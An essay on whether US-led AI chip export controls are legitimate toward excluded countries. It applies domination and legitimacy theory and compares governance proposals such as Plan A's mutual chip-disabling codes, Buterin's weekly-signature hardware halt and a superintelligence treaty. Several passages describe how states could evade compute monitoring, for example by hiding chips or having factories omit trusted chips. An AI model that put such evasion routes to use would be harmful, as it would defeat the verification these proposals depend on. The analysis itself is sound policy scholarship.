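Political theorists in the republican tradition think that having power over people can wrong them even without any threat or order. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Abizadeh notes that his own condition of independence closely resembles Pettit's definition of freedom.

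Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) makes the idea easier to apply by breaking domination into three factors, each a matter of degree: how much the weaker party would lose by leaving the relationship, how much more power the stronger party has, and how arbitrary that power is, meaning how free it is of effective rules and procedures. On this account, a country that depends on a supplier and has no alternative is dominated if the supplier can act arbitrarily, even if the supplier has never refused a sale.

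A government that depends on the club for chips might change its behavior without receiving any demand. Brazil might drop a tax on American technology companies, or vote with Washington at the UN, because a minister worried about the next chip shipment. Washington would not have refused a shipment or stated a condition, so there would be nothing to protest or publish.

Alternatives reduce this danger only if buyers can use them. A common argument for having many states is that people can flee a tyranny, but Abizadeh points out that they can do so only if other states let them in. Similarly, having several supplier governments protects a buyer only if one can sell when another refuses, and American law generally prevents this for finished AI chips.

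Pettit and Lovett would remedy domination differently. Lovett mainly wants power to follow known rules, so for him published criteria, written reasons and a fair appeal would remove much of the domination. Pettit, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), wants the people subject to power to share control over it. If Washington adopted excellent licensing rules but gave foreigners no part in writing them, it would largely satisfy Lovett but not Pettit.

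### Three kinds of control

The tests give different results for a plain refusal, an extraterritorial ban and a conditional sale.

| Who has a claim to a say? | The Netherlands refuses to export a Dutch machine | The US forbids a Dutch firm to sell its machine | The US will sell Brazil chips only if Brazil passes a certain AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State consent | Nobody abroad, unless a treaty promises the sale | The Netherlands | Brazil, whose agreement is enough |
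| All-affected principle | Everyone whom the decision would probably affect | The same | The same |
| Coercion, as Abizadeh defines it | The Dutch exporter | The Dutch firm and its staff | Brazilians whom American penalties would reach |
| Coercion, as Miller defines it | Nobody, if buyers have adequate options | Nobody, if the firm and its buyers have adequate options | Possibly Brazil, because the condition demands one particular act |
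| Domination | Buyers who depend on the machine, if the Dutch can refuse at will | The firm, its government and dependent buyers | Brazil, if it cannot do without the chips |

A plain refusal to sell needs the least justification. The Dutch government is regulating ASML, a Dutch company, under laws that Dutch voters can change. An Indian company that wanted an EUV machine couldn't buy one anywhere else, but that wouldn't give it a right to ASML's work. India could reasonably ask the Dutch government to publish its criteria and explain its decision, which would also make the government's power less arbitrary.

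When the United States forbids ASML to sell its machines, it is clearly using coercion, but mainly against an ally. In another chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Goodin observes that states already apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Goodin argues that foreigners bound by such laws should have a vote, at least on those laws. By that reasoning, the Dutch should have a vote on the MATCH Act, but a Malaysian factory that lost its machine would have no claim to one, because the act does not bind it. Satisfying the allies would therefore not resolve the complaint of the countries that need chips.

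If the club makes chip sales to Brazil depend on Brazil's AI law, it is telling Brazil's Congress which law to pass. Brazilians would still formally have more say than people do in the other cases, because their own representatives would vote on the law.

Whether the proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what Brazil could otherwise expect. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested comparing a proposal with the normal and morally expected course of events. By that test, withholding chips unless Brazil passes the required law is a threat if suppliers ordinarily sell chips to peaceful countries, because Brazil would be worse off than it would expect, but it is an offer if nobody is entitled to expect the chips.

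The content of the condition matters too. Pettit discusses a pharmacist who will sell an urgently needed medicine only at an extortionate price, and counts this as interference because it exploits the patient's need. But a pharmacist may reasonably ask for a prescription because the medicine is dangerous. Requiring Brazil to test very powerful AI models would be like asking for a prescription, while requiring it to cut taxes on American technology companies would be closer to extortion.

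### People who never agreed to the risk

The best defense of chip controls against the consent argument is that people outside the club haven't consented to uncontrolled AI development either. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they went on building more powerful systems. If one of those systems caused a global catastrophe, it would kill people in Kenya who had no vote on the project and no practical way to avoid its effects. On the all-affected principle, Kenyans have at least as strong a claim to a say in those projects as in chip controls.

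International law gives this argument some support. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It ordered limits on the smelter's emissions and the use of instruments to monitor them.

The argument justifies only controls on activities that endanger people elsewhere, such as training the most capable models without adequate safeguards. Banning chips for a weather service, or making chip sales conditional on a country's oil purchases, would need a different justification.

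The controls would also have to bind the supplier states' own companies, since most of the danger probably comes from them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* estimates that all countries other than the United States and China have, combined, only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputer performance. If risk were proportional to computing power, stopping every project in those countries would remove only about a tenth of it. The relationship is surely less simple, but a government that restricts Brazil while leaving its own companies unrestricted is mostly choosing who may impose the risk.

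People disadvantaged by the controls may deserve compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. The driver might never have hurt anyone, so the people the ban makes safer should compensate the driver, perhaps by paying for taxis. Similarly, a country that gives up training powerful models could claim access to safe ones. This resembles Goodin's proposal to compensate people who had no vote, and it would not require a world assembly.

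Chip controls also carry a risk, because a government that could decide who gets computing power might use that control to make its rule permanent. Suppose controls reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 percent to 3 percent but added a 1 percent chance of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the controls would be worth having, but they would do more harm than good if they added a 3 percent chance of tyranny instead. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But since Kenyans have not agreed to the risk of tyranny either, the argument from risk favors the least powerful controls that would work.

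Who may exercise the control is a separate question. If everyone exposed to a danger has a right to stop it, Kenya has that right as much as the Netherlands does. The Dutch have the means because ASML happens to be in Veldhoven. If the right is shared in this way, supplier states would be acting partly on behalf of others, and would have to explain their decisions and let others review them. In the Trail case, although the fumes were harming Americans, the United States agreed with Canada to let a tribunal set the limits. The tribunal had one American member, one Canadian member and a Belgian chairman.

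Forming such a body for AI could take too long. Bernabei and colleagues point out that seven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Negotiating the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took three more years, and bringing it into force took another year. AI might become very dangerous in less than 11 years.

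That is a good reason to let a few governments act first, but not to let them act alone indefinitely. Their controls could have an expiry date, and they could be required to seek wider agreement before renewing them. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, argues that national democracies began with rulers accepting limits on arbitrary power and becoming accountable to a few people, and only later to everyone else. There is also a practical reason to seek wider agreement. According to Bernabei and colleagues, a comprehensive international system would need the support of foreign governments and companies to work.

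### A more modest standard

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy between the consent of every state and a worldwide democracy. They designed it for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Keohane later adapted it for places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, which means that it may make rules and penalize violations, and that others have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. A legitimate institution doesn't have to be perfectly just, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

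The standard is relevant when export controls set rules for how foreigners behave, as the H200 conditions do and the AI Diffusion Rule did, but it does not apply to a plain refusal to sell.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. Today's chip controls have some of this consent. The Netherlands and Japan wrote their own restrictions, though under pressure, and the Dutch are resisting the next round. The United States never asked Brazil and India, also democracies, to approve its rules that apply to them. Buchanan and Keohane do not consider even wide agreement among democracies sufficient. Democracies tend to be rich and to answer to their own voters, so they may agree on something that harms the world's poorest people.

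Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security, liberty and subsistence. Chip controls meet this standard for now, because a country without the newest processors is at a disadvantage but its people do not starve or lose their freedom as a result. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something just because it could. The United States could supply chips to every hospital in Africa, but someone would have to show why it has a duty to do so. This assessment might change if hospitals came to depend on AI and a supplier cut them off.

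An institution meets the criterion of comparative benefit if it provides something valuable that people couldn't get without it, and if no feasible alternative would do much better. Strict controls probably extend the American lead over China, which benefits the United States and countries that fear Chinese power. The benefit to Brazil or Kenya is much less clear. Protection from catastrophic AI would benefit everyone, but current controls do not require anyone to make a model safer. Controls that also bound American developers might meet this criterion considerably better, though governments might not be able to agree on them.

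Integrity is a weaker point. An institution lacks it if its conduct glaringly departs from its stated goals or procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. American officials defend chip controls on national security grounds, yet Washington lets China buy H200s for a fee while pressing the Dutch to stop selling much older machines. Parts of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule are also still in the regulations. Governments may change their minds for good reasons, and selling some chips may serve security by keeping Chinese companies dependent. But a foreign company can't easily tell from the published rules what Washington will do.

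The controls do worst on accountability, which requires standards that officials must meet, information about whether they meet them, and somebody who can penalize them if they don't. The Bureau of Industry and Security is subject to all three, but it answers to Congress and the president, not to the countries its controls affect. Buchanan and Keohane criticized the World Bank on similar grounds. The bank was highly accountable to its largest donors, but that did little for the people its loans affected.

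Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to have enough information to challenge an institution's goals as well as its performance. They compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. American law generally keeps license applications confidential, so a refused buyer's government may not know whether other countries received better treatment. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing intelligence about smugglers would help them. Journalists and independent researchers have supplied some of the missing information, most notably by tracing Megaspeed's chips.

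Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to rule grows stronger as it meets more of these criteria, and that even a serious failing may be tolerable if the alternative is bad enough. The danger of unregulated AI could therefore excuse serious failings in controls that reduced that danger. This excuse is weak for the present controls, because they leave the largest AI projects free to continue. The controls can be defended as one country's decision about what to sell, but they fall well short of the standard for a right to rule when they set rules for data centers in Brazil or Malaysia.

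## Proposals to give other countries a say

Several recent plans would give countries outside the club some part in governing AI chips. Those countries might help decide who may run the chips, have the power to stop them, or vote on the rules. Some plans instead offer data centers, money or access to AI, which a country can receive without gaining any power. For example, if an American company gives a Kenyan university free time on its computers, the university is better off, but the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. One useful test is therefore whether a country could keep what it receives if the giver changed its mind.

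### Plan A

The most detailed of these plans is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group expects superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervenes, and in the scenario the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the plan at length in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his co-authors think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will do something like it.

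*Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would start by tracking chips. They would tell the companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check compliance. They would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centers, which the AI Futures Project estimates would locate 98.5 percent of them. The chips would then go to licensed sites with monitoring equipment that would let each government check what the other was computing. This equipment would take a year or two to develop. A government might hide the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips, but the project calculates that a secret program of that size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

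Since most AI chips come from Taiwan, Chinese inspectors would presumably have to work in TSMC's factories there. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, so the Taiwanese government might well object. The plan needs that government's cooperation, which Alexander's summary takes for granted.

The two governments could also halt each other's computing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why the plan needs this. The world would keep building data centers during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race to superintelligence would be much faster than the one it had prevented. People who think the original race would almost certainly be fatal have little to lose from a faster one. But if the original danger was only 10 percent, the plan could make things much worse. The proposed solution, called mutually assured compute destruction, is that each side could destroy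 the computing capacity the other had added since the deal, which would return both to roughly where they started.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to give the United States and China leverage over each other's AI chips. New American chips could need regular codes from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips could need codes from the United States. Or each country could put its new data centers where the other could seize them in a crisis, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The operators would probably destroy the chips before the data centers were seized.

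Under Plan A, an outside state comes closest to real power by hosting these sites. Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia could ask to see what the data centers were doing, or to own some of them. It could at least threaten to cut off their electricity. But the arrangement works only if the host can't stop its neighbor from seizing the data centers. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers if the reason for putting them there was that Canada was an easy target for the United States. Kokotajlo answers this kind of objection by saying that another country could take Canada's place.

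If the United States switched off Chinese chips, China could switch off American ones, and fear of retaliation should restrain both. Most outside states would not have even this protection, because they could not retaliate. Kenya, for example, could not switch off another country's chips if the chips in Kenya were switched off.

### National regulators and a shared ceiling

Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, so there would be no world regulator. The United States and China would set a limit on how capable AI could be, and raise it for both at the same time. A country could write its own AI law on most subjects, but it would have to accept the limit.

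Companies would have to publish how they trained their models and the records of their research computing, while keeping customers' data private. Kokotajlo expects this to let companies in other countries catch up. Nobody could take this benefit back, because engineers in Brazil, for example, would still know the published training methods. However, the companies would not publish the weights of their best models, so a Brazilian company would still need chips to train its own, and the two largest powers would control the supply.

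In the scenario, AI makes economies grow so fast that governments agree to limit growth to about one doubling a year. They cap computing power and robots with tradable permits, and whoever divides the permits has a great deal of power. In Alexander's example, one economy grows by 150 percent a year and another by 100 percent. If they start at the same size, the faster one is about nine times larger after ten years, since (2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3. An outside state whose allowance grew slightly more slowly could fall behind just as quickly.

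Kokotajlo says the deal would let the United States keep part of its lead over China in computing power, as compensation for giving up secret research. The countries Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" would have to negotiate the size of their benefits.

Kokotajlo describes a somewhat larger role for other countries. The United States and China would consult other governments from the start, and within a year or two most major countries would belong to a body called the Consortium. It would need to include every country with a significant AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain, so the Netherlands and South Korea would have to be included, but Kenya would not. Kokotajlo admits that the authors "sort of handwave" over how much power each member would have.

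### Bargaining power as a decision procedure

The scenario includes an example of how the members would settle a dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because tests done before release mean little if the system later learns something dangerous. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, governments ban a training practice if most countries consider it unsafe, with each country's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

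*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is hardly a procedure. Agreements are supposed to narrow what countries fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is meant to produce different results from those the stronger country could impose. Under Plan A, governments would have detailed arrangements for destroying each other's chips but almost none for resolving a disagreement before it reached that point. The critic expects governments to be very reluctant to sign such a deal.

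The missing procedure may also be hard to create. When only two countries vote, every disagreement is a tie. Other countries could break the tie, but the critic doubts that Washington or Beijing would let them.

The voting index from earlier in this report helps explain why. If voting weight matched current shares of AI supercomputing, the United States would have about three quarters of it and could win every vote alone. If growth elsewhere left the United States with 45 percent, China with 40 and all other countries with 15, no group would have a majority, but any two would. If the other countries always voted together, each group would be decisive in a third of the possible orderings, so the other countries would have as much formal power as the United States. The United States and China would therefore probably each insist on a veto, which would reduce the other countries' score to zero.

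One of the plan's authors replied to the critique in the LessWrong comments, saying that they had debated how much structure to include and thought they had included the right amount. The author invited anyone with a better idea for a governing body to propose it, and said the team might work on one later. Even without one, the author argued, transparency and the mutual power to destroy chips would significantly improve on the present, and governments could handle the rest case by case.

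In the interview, Kokotajlo similarly defends the deal by comparing it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials from two hostile countries worked together constantly on problems that no treaty could have anticipated. Governments could likewise negotiate further rules once the basic deal was in place. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* suggests another answer, that transparency is itself the main way the regulations get decided. If everyone can see the research, experts everywhere can argue about whether it is safe.

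That would give outside states a voice they lack today. An Indian scientist could point out a danger in an American training run while it was still under way. But in the scenario's own example, the public argument ends with a phone call between two presidents.

The defense is strongest when the deal is compared with having no deal. It is weaker against the critic's later point about misuse. Radar can show whether nuclear missiles are coming, but an AI emergency has no comparable signal, only the judgment of experts, who often disagree. China might therefore fear that an unstable American president would use the switch in an unrelated quarrel. China might also use the switch itself if it thought the American economy depended more heavily on AI than its own did.

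Vitalik Buterin has suggested agreeing on warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a pandemic far worse than usual. If enough of them occurred, both sides of the argument about AI would take a slowdown more seriously. An outside state could gain from this, because powerful states have less influence over a decision when governments have already agreed on the rule for making it. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since people have often ignored warning signs they once thought obvious.

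It is also uncertain whether the United States and China would accept Plan A. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. If the two governments did reach a deal, they would probably have conceded so much to each other that they would be willing to concede little to other countries.

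### Three signatures a week

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposed a way to slow AI in an emergency without letting any government switch off another country's chips. He would first try legal liability for AI developers and users. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

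Under one proposal, large-scale AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip. The hardware would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, provided digital signatures every week. Consumer devices would be exempt.

The signatures would be the same for every machine. Buterin's bodies would in effect publish a single weekly authorization for all AI chips. In Petrie's licensing scheme, by contrast, each chip sends a request with its own random number, so the authority can answer one chip and ignore another. To cut off Brazil under Buterin's proposal, the signers would have to withhold the authorization from everyone, including themselves, because anyone who received it could copy it and send it to Brazil by telephone. Buterin suggests that chips could even require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, a shared record that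 is very hard to alter.

The scheme therefore prevents selective punishment by design, while Plan A relies on fear of retaliation to prevent it. The scheme would also make exemptions difficult. Buterin worries that governments would soon exempt their own armed forces from a pause that depended on legal orders.

All three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the world's AI computing by not signing. In general, if a chip needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals will halt it. If only two of the three signatures were required, two bodies would have to refuse.

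Requiring all three signatures instead of two makes the chips more likely to stop in a real emergency, but also more likely to stop by accident. If each body independently has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to sign in any week because of a technical fault, requiring all three signatures gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶). Requiring only two reduces that chance to about 0.02 percent. But in a real emergency, if each body independently has an even chance of recognizing the danger and refusing to sign, requiring all three would stop the chips seven times in eight, while requiring two would stop them only half the time.

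Requiring all three signatures also makes blackmail easier. A single body could demand almost anything in return for signing, though refusing to sign would hurt its own country's hospitals and banks too. If two signatures were enough, it would need a second body to refuse with it.

What outside states gained would depend on who appointed the signers. If Washington, Beijing and Brussels each chose one, Kenya would be safe from being singled out but would have no more say than before. If the UN General Assembly chose one, outside states together would have a veto over all large-scale AI computing. That would greatly increase their power, but they could use it only to stop everything, as they might if they feared a catastrophe. They could not stop one American project or get more chips for themselves. Buterin would require a body without military ties, but this leaves largely open whom that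 body should answer to.

The scheme would depend on the chipmakers as much as on the signers. A factory could leave the trusted chip out of some processors, or program a batch to accept a different key, and a government could then still spare its own data centers or single out another country's. Buterin envisions random inspections, but outside states would need their own inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea to trust them.

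Buterin's scheme also covers only chips that somebody has agreed to sell. The United States could refuse to license any more for Brazil, and the signatures could not prevent that. Older chips without the mechanism would keep running during a halt, and American companies own more of those than anyone else. Combining the scheme with a promise to sell would protect buyers better than either alone.

### A certificate or a prohibition

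Belfield's 2025 proposal combines four institutions. National governments would regulate the most computationally demanding AI systems. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would help align these rules and check that governments enforced them. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips in quantity only if the agency had certified their regulation. The United States and its allies would then train the most advanced models with private companies in a joint public project.

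Certification would be an improvement for a country such as Brazil, because a refusal would have to rest on a published standard, and a country that met the standard could expect to buy chips. Brazil's influence over the standard would depend on how the agency was run. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose full membership elects 22 of the 35 board members, with seats for every region. A similar board for AI would give buyers a substantial part in writing the rules.

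But the suppliers could leave the Secure Chips Agreement, and certification by the agency would not in itself provide any chips. The joint training project would also belong to the United States and its allies. Other countries might get access to its models, but they would have no obvious control over what it built.

The draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence would go further than Belfield's plan, because it would ban the most dangerous work everywhere, including in the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s doing 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to reach the training limit, so smaller clusters could safely go unmonitored.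 People could keep using existing AI systems.

The treaty fits the argument from risk better than any of the other plans, since it would restrict the companies that create most of the danger. Outside states would receive protection instead of a share of chips. They would have less say in how that protection worked, because the drafters expect the United States and China to lead the coalition. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, coalition members could also sabotage the project or, as a last resort, use military force.

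The drafters accept that the treaty would end the United States' technological lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than they expect from the present course. For a country like Kenya, with no prospect of building superintelligence soon, the treaty looks good as long as its members keep to its purpose, but Kenya could do little if they did not.

### The United Nations and China's alternative

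The UN can give every country a formal voice but controls no chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. The panel is meant to inform governments without telling them what to do, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, not a binding decision.

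UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for global rules on AI. He can propose such rules but cannot impose them. On most matters, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to its members. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The US government has shown little interest in giving the UN more power over AI. In September 2025, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The following February, the General Assembly approved the membership of the scientific panel with 117 votes in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

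*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that governments could make access to chips conditional on inspection. The advisers add that this also makes compute contested, since some countries already restrict its export. A UN inspection service could give outside states independent information about the largest AI projects. That would be valuable even if the UN could not stop those projects, because governments can only object to risks they know about.

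In 2025 Li Qiang proposed a second forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. China presents it mainly as a way to help developing countries build their AI industries and to coordinate rules. Members might receive training, open models and perhaps Chinese equipment, but that would depend on how much China could spare.

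The organization could help outside states by giving them another offer to compare with Washington's. It would give them power if they could vote on something China controls, such as exports of gallium, rare earths or Huawei's chips. Li's proposal did not include such a vote. Without one, members would be cooperating with a second potential supplier on that supplier's terms.

### Why suppliers would share control

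| Proposal | Who can permit the use of chips | Who can stop it | Who can change the rules | What an outside state receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | National regulators, below a limit that the US and China set | The US and China, for each other's newer chips | Mainly the US and China, by bargaining | Published research, access to AI, data centers and a share of the wealth |
| Buterin's signatures | Three international bodies together, for all chips at once | Any one of the three | Whoever appoints the signers and oversees the chip design | Protection from being singled out after a sale |
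| Belfield's institutions | Supplier states, for countries with certified regulation | Supplier states | Members, probably with the US and its allies in the lead | A known way to qualify for chips |
| Superintelligence treaty | National governments, below the limits on training | Members, if necessary by force | Members, with the US and China in the lead | Protection from other countries' most dangerous projects |
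| UN dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | The General Assembly can make recommendations | A seat and expert advice |
| China's organization | China, for its own exports | China, for its own exports | Members, on terms still to be negotiated | Training, technology and another possible partner |

Most of these proposals give outside states benefits, but Buterin's could give them a veto if they appointed a signer, and Belfield's could give them votes on safety standards. Both would require the supplier states to accept limits on a power they now have, so those states would need a reason to agree.

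The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. Its members, mostly rich at first, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as a chip club would. China and India still refused to join without help to pay for substitutes. With more than two billion future refrigerator buyers between them, they could have undone much of the protocol's benefit by making the chemicals themselves. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help pay for substitutes, and both countries joined within about two years. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group.

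The developing countries got equal voting power because the rich ones could not solve the problem without them. Similar reasoning explains why Plan A gives China a large say and Kenya a small one, since China can build dangerous AI and the United States can't easily stop it. Kokotajlo likewise expects other countries to join the arrangement as they catch up.

Some outside states have something the suppliers need. Malaysia has many data centers, and smugglers could hide chips there, so Plan A's inspectors would need permission to look for them. The Gulf states have energy and money, and several countries could refuse to host the data centers that the plan would place in neutral countries. Those governments could ask for votes in return. Most poor countries have too little to offer alone and would do better to bargain as a group, as they did in the ozone negotiations.

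The suppliers may also expect their power to fade. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that leading states have sometimes used institutions to limit their own power while they were strong, so that weaker countries would accept an order that lasted after the leaders declined. If Washington expects Chinese chips to end the allies' control in the 2030s, it might prefer lasting safety rules that other countries helped write to a few more years of deciding alone. This argument is less persuasive to a government that thinks superintelligence will arrive before then and make its lead permanent.

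A voting rule like the ozone fund's could work for chips, with supplier states in one group and buyers in the other. A veto over new rules would not help a country that objects to existing ones, however. Buyers' votes would count for much more if the controls expired every few years unless both groups renewed them. The United States could still withdraw and return to licensing chips on its own as long as the chips depended on American technology.
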